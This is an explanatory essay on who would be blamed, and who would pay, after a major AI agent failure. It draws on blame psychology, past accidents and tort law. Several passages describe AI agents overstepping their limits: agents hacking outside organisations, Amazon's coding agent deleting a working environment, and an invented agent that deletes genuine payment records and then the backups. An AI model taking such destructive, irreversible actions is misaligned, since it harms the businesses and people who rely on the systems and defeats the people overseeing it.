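# Who would be blamed after a major AI disaster, and how that prospect shapes AI labs now

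## How blame is assigned after a disaster

When a disaster kills people or destroys a great deal of property, the public, the press, courts and governments look for someone to blame. Psychologists, lawyers and political scientists have studied how they choose, mostly after accidents, crimes and failures of public services. Businesses now use artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which are systems that take actions on computers to reach a goal with little supervision of each step. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a study of AI and legal fault, note that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations in 2026. After a far more harmful failure, the blame could fall on the worker most directly involved, the company that built the system, that company's leaders, or nobody in particular. The few companies that train the most capable models, known as labs, have reason to care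 who would be blamed, and their expectations may change how they act before anything goes wrong.

### Cause, blame, liability and punishment

People use the word "responsible" for four things: causation, blame, liability and punishment. Roughly, a person causes a harm if it would not have happened without their actions. Blame is the judgment that a person or organization is at fault for a harm, whether or not a legal penalty follows. A driver whose well-serviced brakes fail without warning causes a collision, but few people would hold the driver at fault. A person or organization is liable if the law requires them to pay for a harm or be punished for it. Punishment is the penalty itself, such as a court's sentence or dismissal by an employer.

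International rules separate the investigation of an air crash's causes from the assignment of blame. Under *Annex 13* (2024) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Any proceedings over blame or liability must be separate, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015).

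Liability can also fall on a party that hardly anyone blames. Many accident claims require negligence, so the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability even a careful defendant pays. Some American states also apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole award from any one of several defendants at fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault. That victim can collect $99,000 from a defendant who is also only 1% at fault, and would want to if the defendant responsible for the other 98% had little money.

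People can be punished before anyone has established fault. In August 2000, the exam results of thousands of Scottish school-leavers were missing or wrong. The chief executive of the exam authority resigned on the third day, eleven weeks before consultants published their report on the failure, according to the chronology in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007).

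### The Path Model of Blame

The most detailed psychological account of how people get from a bad event to a culprit is the Path Model of Blame, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) set out in *A Theory of Blame*. They separate blame from anger, which a person can feel about the weather, and from the judgment that an act was wrong, which people often make without giving grounds. Blame is aimed at a person or group, and the community expects whoever expresses it to say why the target deserves it. The model describes the order in which people look for those grounds:

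1. Did something happen that broke a norm? People notice this quickly and with little effort.
2. Did a person or group cause it? If the observer finds nobody, anger or sadness may follow, but blame has no target.
3. Did they do it on purpose? From here the observer takes one of two paths.
4. If they did, what were their reasons? Self-defence can reduce the blame to very little, while a selfish or vengeful motive adds to it.
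5. If they did not, should they have prevented it, and could they have? Malle and colleagues call these obligation and capacity. Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it.

When information comes in piece by piece, Malle and colleagues expect observers to ask these questions in roughly this order, because the later ones make no sense until the earlier ones have answers. Observers sometimes learn most of the answers at once, as when they hear news of a school shooting.

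If an AI agent wrecked a company's records, people would normally judge the damage unintentional, since neither its makers nor its users wanted it. Blame would then depend almost entirely on obligation (whether they had a duty to prevent the damage) and capacity (whether they could have prevented it). Malle and colleagues admit that the evidence on obligation is thin, because most experiments describe people who plainly had a duty to prevent the harm. The studies that did vary obligation found a considerable effect. People hold those in senior positions to stronger obligations and blame them more. The evidence on capacity is better. Even four-year-olds consider whether somebody could have foreseen the result. In one experiment, participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to the fact that putting on seat belts would have prevented the harm. Skipping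 an easy safeguard is therefore likely to attract a lot of blame after an AI failure, even if dozens of other measures might also have helped.

Obligations usually come from roles, and observers can often recognise them immediately. Everybody knows, for example, that drivers have a duty to avoid killing pedestrians. Roles in the AI industry are newer, so people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whose job it was to prevent the harm. Malle and colleagues point out that knowing of a risk may also oblige a person to take special care over it. This matters for a lab that tests its models for dangerous behaviour and records the results.

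Other psychologists doubt that people are this orderly. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, proposes that people judge a harmful event spontaneously, and that an unfavourable judgment leads them to review the evidence in a way that supports blame. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replies to Malle and colleagues that judgments of blame and of cause may influence each other. Malle and colleagues accept that emotion and motive play a part. They answer that people are expected to give grounds for blame, which others can check, and that this keeps their judgments tied to evidence. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later restatement of the model, develops the same point. This check is probably weaker in the first days of a disaster, when there is little evidence to check a claim against, so Alicke's description seems the better guide to that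 period. The Path Model should do better once an inquiry or a trial forces people to give their grounds.

### Blame avoidance

People who might be blamed try to avoid blame before it is assigned. The modern study of how they do this began with *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986). The paper argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, and Weaver traced this to voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. Such politicians will pass decisions to others, find scapegoats, keep awkward subjects off the agenda, and even give up powers that could have earned them credit.

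Hood's *The Blame Game* extended the idea to public organisations at every level and sorted methods of avoiding blame into three kinds. One kind, presentational strategies, is meant to shape what people think through excuses, spin or silence. For example, during a row over English exam grades in 2002, the education minister denied responsibility and refused an independent inquiry, then launched one two days later.

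Agency strategies move formal responsibility to someone else. For example, the United States Congress several times let a commission choose which military bases to close, and legislators could only accept or reject the list as a whole. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) describes such commissions as "a collective fig leaf" against voters' anger.

Policy strategies consist of choosing procedures that are easy to defend, such as strict protocols or formulas that leave no room for discretion. For example, several European countries have tied public pensions to life expectancy by formula, so that cuts take effect without politicians having to decide again. This gives politicians only limited protection from blame. Weaver reports that Swedish and German politicians softened such cuts shortly before elections.

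These methods fit the Path Model well. A minister who denies that there is a problem is disputing that anything broke a norm. Handing a task to a commission or a contractor moves the obligation, and an official who followed the protocol can claim to have done everything the job required. Hood, Jennings and colleagues observe that agency and policy strategies can deflect blame only if they are in place before a failure. Once the story has broken, an organisation is left mostly with presentational strategies. A lab worried about future blame would therefore have to act now, in its contracts, division of duties and written procedures.

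Motives are hard to establish from the outside. In a review of Hood's *The Blame Game*, Boerbaitz objects that an agency head may delegate work because specialists do it better or because they will then take the blame, and that the two arrangements can look identical. Hood holds that the distinction does not always matter, because a reorganisation meant to avoid blame can still improve the service.

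### From first explanations to reform

A disaster usually leads to initial explanations, then an official inquiry, then lawsuits and sometimes prosecutions, and finally reform. These stages overlap and can repeat.

Hood, Jennings and colleagues tested the prediction that officials retreat in stages, first denying that there is a problem, then admitting the problem but denying responsibility, then admitting both. They followed about 100 days of coverage in six newspapers for each of the two exam failures, in Scotland in 2000 and in England in 2002. The prediction fit only loosely, because ministers in both countries announced inquiries before they tried denial, and the Scottish exam authority was apologising from the start. But ministers took between two and three weeks from the start of the media storm to admit both the problem and their responsibility, and they tried most of the alternatives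 first. Few of the responses helped much. Nothing the Scottish ministers did was associated with a change in the next day's level of blame. In England, two attempts at instant rebuttal were followed by more blame. Five responses were followed by less blame, and four of those included an apology or a remedy.

*Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, a later study by Hood, Jennings and Copeland, examined personal scandals of four heads of government in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. It again found partial support for the staged retreat, and only the leader's personal statements had a systematic effect on the next day's coverage. All this evidence concerns politicians and public bodies. Company executives answer more to shareholders and courts than to voters, and their lawyers may advise against the admissions that seem to calm the press.

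Official inquiries are slower, and the public has usually heard several rival explanations before the final report. For air accidents, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, gives 30 days for a preliminary report of the facts and 12 months for a public final report, with an interim statement on each anniversary if the work takes longer. An inquiry may not end the argument. The exam stories resurfaced when reports came out and committees held hearings. In England, the minister dismissed the head of the exam regulator, who then accused ministers of interfering, which led to a new round of denials.

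Lawsuits can take years. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a case against the American health insurer UnitedHealth. In 2023 families of dead patients sued, alleging that an algorithm had denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew of a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. The case was still open in spring 2026. A criminal case is harder to bring, because prosecutors must prove the charge against a particular person or company to a higher standard.

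Reform may change the rules, the organisation or only the people in charge. Scotland's new education minister, for example, sacked the exam authority's whole board immediately after taking office. Organisations also use reform to prepare for the next failure. In Boerbaitz's example, an agency director responds to a failure by handing some of the office's duties to an advisory board. The agency may work better as a result, and the director will have somebody else to blame if it fails again.

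### The parties to an AI failure

Several parties are usually involved when an AI model harms someone. The developer trains the model. The deployer uses it in its own product or service, as Microsoft did when it built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4, an example Nguyen and colleagues mention. A contractor may connect the model to the deployer's computers, and an operator or user gives it tasks or watches it work. Killoran and Park write that developers face product liability, deployers face negligence claims, and users may lose compensation if they were careless. Developers and deployers can also divide the cost by contract, before or after the harm. Some people blame the AI system itself, but under current American law it is not a legal person and cannot be sued or made to pay.

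The following incident is invented. A lab trains an agent and sells access to it. A payments company, which moves money between shops, employers and banks, buys access to have the agent tidy its transaction records overnight. A small contractor sets the agent up and, to save time, gives it permission to delete files, including the backups. One night-shift operator monitors it alongside several other systems and has a button to stop it. One night the agent mistakes a large set of genuine records for duplicates and deletes them. When the backups restore them, it deletes the backups too. The operator notices an alert after eleven minutes and presses the button, but it is too late. Shops and workers go unpaid for weeks, some businesses fail, and the losses reach $10 billion.

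The inquiry learns that the lab's tests had found a few cases in which the agent deleted data to finish a task. The lab's chief executive had seen those results before approving the release, and one paragraph of the customer documentation mentioned them. The payments company had recently cut its night shift from three operators to one.

| Party | Obligation to prevent the loss | Capacity to prevent it |
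|---|---|---|
| The lab (developer) | Open to dispute, since it had no dealings with the shops and workers | Knew of the fault in general, but could not see how the contractor had set the agent up |
| The payments company (deployer) | Clear: it held the records and its customers relied on it | Chose the agent, the contractor and the staffing |
| The contractor | Clear, within the job it took on | Could have protected the backups at almost no cost |
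| The operator | Clear: watching the agent was the job | Eleven minutes, one alert and several other screens |

There are four forecasts of who would be blamed for such a loss. The first is that blame would fall on the operator or the contractor, who were closest to the failure and whose mistakes are the easiest to describe. The second is that the lab would pay, because it built the agent, knew of the fault and has the most money. The third is that the public and prosecutors would want to punish a named individual at the top, most likely the chief executive who approved the release. The fourth and bleakest is that each party would blame the others, with some justification, and nobody in particular would be held responsible for the $10 billion loss.

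## The view that the nearest person or contractor takes the blame

People who expect the nearest worker to take the blame draw mostly on accidents with older kinds of automation, such as nuclear plant controls and aircraft autopilots. The anthropologist Elish named the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation for working properly. Elish thinks this can happen unintentionally as well as by design.

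### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had to infer the water level from an auxiliary tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

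Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found deeper problems in how the plant was run, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects that this account leaves out the managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers of a control room that gave its staff false information. The nuclear industry later reformed itself, but twenty years after the accident a journalist still maintained in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone.

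Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two fairly junior pilots to fly without the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The control sticks gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back on. All 228 people on board died, four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

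French investigators listed the aircraft's warning systems, the crew's training and the crew's response among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model.

### Why operators are easy to blame

The operator is usually the person the public can see. People can identify the pilot who was at the scene, but few could name the engineers who chose the sensors. The operator's mistake also comes just before the harm, so it is easy to describe as the cause. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the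 first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. The operators also had no way of knowing anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer.

Rules often put the operator formally in charge as well. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the computer controls. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, if a bad handover causes an accident, as on Flight 447, only the pilot has failed.

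In the Path Model's terms, everyone can see that the operator had an obligation to prevent the harm, and they assume the operator also had the capacity to do so. Elish argues that this assumption is often wrong. People are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have been watching for hours, and they lose skills they no longer practise because the machine normally does the work. Google changed the direction of its self-driving car programme after deciding it could not solve this problem.

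A company also has less to lose by blaming an operator than by blaming its product. It can dismiss a worker in a day, but admitting that its product is unsafe may lead to recalls, lost sales and lawsuits. Killoran and Park describe scapegoating in general as moving blame onto less powerful people to protect more powerful ones. Contractors can serve the same purpose. When a lab hires an outside firm such as Irregular, which tests AI models for hacking ability, the contract can also serve as what Hood calls an agency strategy, a way to limit blame by assigning responsibility to others.

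The philosopher David Danks fears that AI will make such arrangements routine. In the University of Virginia's *Q&A*, a 2026 interview, he describes a radiologist who must sign off on all of an AI's diagnoses but has no time to check them. The signature makes the radiologist accountable for errors in decisions they had no real part in, and Danks warns that people in such jobs would become "perpetual scapegoats". His example goes further than Elish's cases, because the pilots of Flight 447 had a real job to do, while the radiologist is there largely so that somebody is accountable. Danks sees some signs of this future but does not treat it as settled, and he would prefer the companies that build the systems to bear some of the liability.

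### The Uber crash in Tempe

The closest precedent for an AI failure is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In the following days, television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

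The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings twenty months after the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and each time the label changed it ignored where she had been before. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay before braking to deal with false alarms. After the delay, the car still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to make an emergency stop only if this would prevent a collision altogether.

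Uber had also removed several safeguards. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. When British researchers later recreated the crash with a standard Volvo of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In autumn 2017 Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Supervisors rarely reviewed video of the operators, although researchers have consistently found that people are poor at monitoring automation. The NTSB's chair called the crash "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

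Even so, the NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Her lawyers later disputed part of this account, saying she had been looking at a work messaging program on a different phone.

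Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its report, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, ten months after the NTSB published its findings about Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame because a crash was bound to happen with only one person in the car, while the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

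Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, but Vasquez only had to look through the windscreen and could have braked. The case supports the narrower claim that a worker who was at fault may be the only one to face criminal punishment, even when investigators have found serious faults in the company. Uber still paid the family, stopped testing on public roads for nine months and created a separate safety department.

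### Amazon's coding agents

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon disputed this, and the technology news site GeekWire summarised both accounts. Four people told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon publicly attributed it to "user error", saying that somebody had set the access controls wrongly. It also said that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region, and that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem.

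Amazon has a point, because the agent could not have deleted the system without the access that somebody gave it. But the access did harm only because the agent then used it to delete a working system. A senior employee told the *Financial Times* that such outages were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review this kind of access, which suggests that its procedures were partly at fault. Amazon also sells coding agents, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation in which the agent was not at fault.

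The dispute resumed in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report about a document that staff prepared for a meeting on the outages. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. In its second reply, Amazon stated that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. An engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this "user error", but conceded that its own systems had let the error do more damage than it should have. It also denied having made senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues, as Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reported. In both replies, Amazon blamed the user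 but did not name an engineer.

### Whether the blame stays with the operator

The official account of a disaster can change a great deal. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. That August, Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken rules and disabled safety systems. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the UN's nuclear agency, relied on this account in its 1986 report and stressed the operators' violations.

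After Soviet specialists re-examined the accident, the panel revised its view in a 1992 report known as INSAG-7, giving much more weight to the reactor's design. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could briefly raise the reactor's power, because the control rods had graphite sections that had this effect as they entered the core. The designers had known about this, but the operators had not. The panel also found that several of the supposed violations had broken no rule in force at the time, although it still criticised the operators for others. None of the reactor's designers stood trial, but a Soviet court had by then convicted six of the plant's managers and staff and sentenced three of them, including the director, to ten years in a labour camp.

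At Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, blame reached the top much faster. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people by exploiting a flaw in the company's web software, for which a fix had been available for two months. The chief executive, Richard Smith, retired less than three weeks after Equifax announced the breach, after the heads of information technology and security had already left. Smith told Congress that he was ultimately responsible, but he also said one employee had failed to pass on the instruction to install the fix. The day before he testified, Equifax had dismissed a senior technology manager, Graeme Payne, for not forwarding an email alert that had gone to more than 400 people.

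Congressional investigators were not satisfied with this explanation. They obtained the company's emails, interviewed Payne, and found outdated systems, confused lines of authority, and a monitoring device that had missed the theft because its security certificate had expired 19 months earlier. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal regulators, states and consumers.

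The quality of the inquiry explains part of the difference between these cases. The Chernobyl panel first relied on officials of the state that had designed and built the reactor, and revised its conclusions when it had better evidence. But even a good inquiry may not shift the blame, since the NTSB examined Uber's decisions thoroughly and Vasquez was still the only person prosecutors charged. The agency does not assign fault, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

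Surviving records also affect who is blamed, and they can count against the operator as well as the company. In Tempe, a camera in the car filmed Vasquez looking down, but there was no comparable footage of Uber's managers deciding to remove the second operator. At Equifax, emails showed how many people had received the same alert as Payne. Investigators can blame people higher up without understanding everything that happened inside an AI model. Killoran and Park point out that full traceability is rare in aviation and pharmaceuticals, yet people can still be held responsible for decisions about design and use. The most useful records therefore show who approved a system and what they knew about it.

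Blame is also more likely to move from the nearest person to the organization when victims are able to sue. Equifax faced millions of consumers, whose lawyers could combine their claims, and state governments with their own lawyers. Herzberg's family settled quickly, so no civil trial examined Uber's decisions in public. Soviet citizens had no realistic way to sue the state that had built the reactor. Amazon reported receiving no customer inquiries about the December outage, so nobody outside the company had much reason to challenge its explanation. These are only a few cases, but the contrast between Uber and Equifax suggests that lawsuits may matter more than the inquiry in making a company pay, though they do not decide whom prosecutors charge.

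### The prediction for the invented incident

In the invented case of the deleted payment records, this view predicts that the public would first hear about the operator who took eleven minutes to press the button. The payments company would suspend the operator and fire the contractor that let the agent delete backups. The lab would call the loss a configuration error and point to the warning in its documentation. The contractor would probably attract more lasting blame than the operator, because its mistake was much easier to avoid. Any criminal charges in the first year would most likely be against the operator or someone at the contractor.

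The prediction is much weaker for the years that follow. Thousands of shops and workers would have lost money, and many could sue. Neither the operator nor a small contractor could pay more than a tiny fraction of $10 billion, so the victims' lawyers would look for richer defendants. They would also know about the lab's test results and the payments company's cuts to the night shift. Blame would probably stay with the operator and the contractor only if those facts had never come out.

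## The view that the company that built the system pays

Victims have reasons to sue a lab besides its money. A lab knows more about its model than anyone else because it trained and tested the model and usually kept the results. It also has more control, since a customer can stop using an agent but only the lab can retrain it or withdraw it from every customer at once. In the Path Model's terms, the lab has a great deal of capacity to prevent harm, even if people disagree about its obligations. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks frontier labs are often in the best position to bear the main responsibility. She adds that companies hosting or deploying a model may owe a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

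Whether the lab pays will depend mostly on tort law, which lets people sue for harms others cause them. American labs face few rules before they release a model, so tort law governs them by default, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is the only kind of tort claim that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law, according to Ramakrishnan. A victim has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

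Duty means that the defendant was legally required to take care to avoid this kind of harm to people like the victim. Companies generally owe that duty to anybody they might foreseeably injure, but courts are much less willing to find a duty when the victim has lost only money. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Under existing rules, the customer would have no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer was careless. The shops and workers in the invented incident have the same problem, since they lost a great deal of money but suffered no injury or property damage.

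Ramakrishnan wants judges to widen the duty so that developers must take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them. That might not help the shops, because a clerk who deleted records by mistake would be careless but would not have committed a crime or a deliberate tort. Another version of the proposal would help them more, because it would require developers to take care not to release a model that violates clear expectations of safety, including those of people who never bought it.

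Breach means the defendant did not take reasonable care. A lab cannot avoid a finding of breach just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. The paper argues that voluntary standards for AI, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, can already influence what a court considers reasonable. In the invented incident, the victims' lawyers would ask why a lab that had seen its agent delete data only mentioned it in one paragraph of the documentation.

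Causation is hard to prove because the victims must connect the harm to the careless part of what the lab did. If the lab should have tested the agent for another month, the victims would have to show that the extra tests would have led the lab to fix the agent or delay its release. The lab would also point out that the contractor had given the agent permission to delete the backups. A harm can have several legal causes, so this argument would more likely reduce the lab's share of the fault than end the case.

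Finally, the victims have to show how much they lost. Unpaid wages are easy to count, but the loss from a shop that closed three months later is harder to establish, since the shop might have closed anyway.

### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI, thinks negligence law puts too heavy a burden on victims. People whose dynamite or pet tiger injures somebody have to pay, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way. His earlier post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), also called for wider use of punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

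Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The usual test comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow. The activity must create a large and foreseeable risk even when people take reasonable care, and it must not be common. Weil thinks training frontier models clearly meets the second condition for now, because it takes enormous computing resources, and expects the argument to be over the first. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favours strict liability, because AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do.

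Weil's main argument concerns harms that nobody knows how to prevent. To win a negligence case, the victim usually has to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. If a model does something that current science could neither predict nor prevent, there may be no such precaution, and the victim gets nothing even though the lab chose to take the risk. Under strict liability the lab would pay anyway, so it would have to consider that cost when deciding whether to build or release the model.

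Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is too great. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anybody to use. A lab that told a jury it could not control its model would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. A California law also stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

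Weil also worries that victims will rarely be able to trace a harm through the inner workings of a model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker evidence of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, as they did for workers with cancer who sued asbestos manufacturers.

Ramakrishnan's own objection is that strict liability would make labs pay for all the harm their models do, although they collect only part of the benefit. For example, a chatbot that helps doctors with diagnoses might be right more often than they are, but still suggest a plausible, incorrect diagnosis that leads to a patient's death. A developer that had to pay in every such case might make the chatbot refuse difficult questions, and more patients could die as a result. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits directly. But a general subsidy would not stop a lab from blocking the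 particular answers most likely to lead to lawsuits, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could design one precise enough to do so.

A more modest proposal is to limit strict liability to the most dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, but it faces legal obstacles. Courts have usually refused to apply strict liability to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. Powerful models may also become too widespread to count as uncommon. Ramakrishnan is also concerned that some labs could not afford the damages and that labs would have an incentive to avoid discovering risks, though the second concern applies to negligence as well.

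Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Without it, victims would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while people are still working out what reasonable AI safety involves. Calo's prediction seems sound for judges, who would have to stretch a narrow legal category to cover a technology that many people use every day, but legislators could still create strict liability by statute. The choice between strict liability and negligence matters most when a careful lab's model does harm anyway, and less in the invented incident, where the lab already knew of the fault.

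### The proposed malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan agrees with critics of the negligence standard that it can be unfair to make victims prove exactly what a lab did wrong. The lab holds the evidence, and getting it costs money. That expense lowers the settlement victims can expect and may discourage some from suing.

The proposed solution is a rule for clear malfunctions. A victim who showed that the model had obviously misbehaved could put the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still decide that the lab had been careful. In a stronger version, the lab would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction: behaviour that would be a crime or deliberate tort if a human did it, behaviour that violates clear public expectations of safety, or behaviour that the developer had intended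 to prevent.

Courts already reason this way about ordinary accidents. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless. Lior argues that a court likewise need not understand a driverless car's software to find fault when the car runs a red light.

An agent that deletes genuine records and then deletes the backups that restored them would probably count as malfunctioning under the second or third definition. The lab would argue that the agent had only used the permissions the contractor gave it. Under the malfunction rule, a jury would probably get to decide between these explanations. But the rule would not solve the problem that the shops and workers lost only money.

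### Product liability in America and Europe

Product liability is a separate set of rules for defective goods, and some of those rules do not require the victim to prove carelessness. American courts have not settled whether AI models are products or services. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot made by Character.AI was a product, in a case brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle that case and four others in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question.

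Even if other courts agree, the effect may be smaller than it sounds. Ramakrishnan notes that many product cases depend on whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. Product liability also generally covers only things a company sells or distributes commercially, so it would not apply if an agent escaped during a lab's own tests, or if thieves copied a model and used it in an attack.

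The European Union has gone further. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume one if the harm came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, which is similar to Ramakrishnan's proposal. A company cannot avoid these duties through its contracts. The EU had also planned a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

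The new directive would do little for the victims of the invented incident, even if they lived in Europe. Only individuals can claim under it, so incorporated shops would get nothing. It covers death, injury, damage to personal property and the loss of data not used for work, but not unpaid wages. A European physically injured by a defective AI system would have a much stronger claim than one who lost a month's pay.

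### Deepwater Horizon

The largest precedent for making a company pay is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil poured from the well for 87 days. Three companies blamed one another: BP, which was in charge of the well; Transocean, which owned the rig and employed most of its crew; and Halliburton, which had supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

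In September 2014 Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, assigned 67% of the fault for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. He found BP grossly negligent and the other two negligent. By 2018 BP put its total bill at about $65 billion, including a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five states. Transocean paid about $1.6 billion in its main settlements and Halliburton about $1.1 billion. BP therefore bore about 96% of the three companies' combined costs.

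The law and the contracts both contributed to this. A federal statute makes the company in charge of a well pay for the damage from a spill without proof of negligence. The statute normally caps that payment, but BP waived the cap, which gross negligence would have removed anyway. BP had also promised in its drilling contract to cover pollution claims against Transocean, and Barbier largely enforced that promise.

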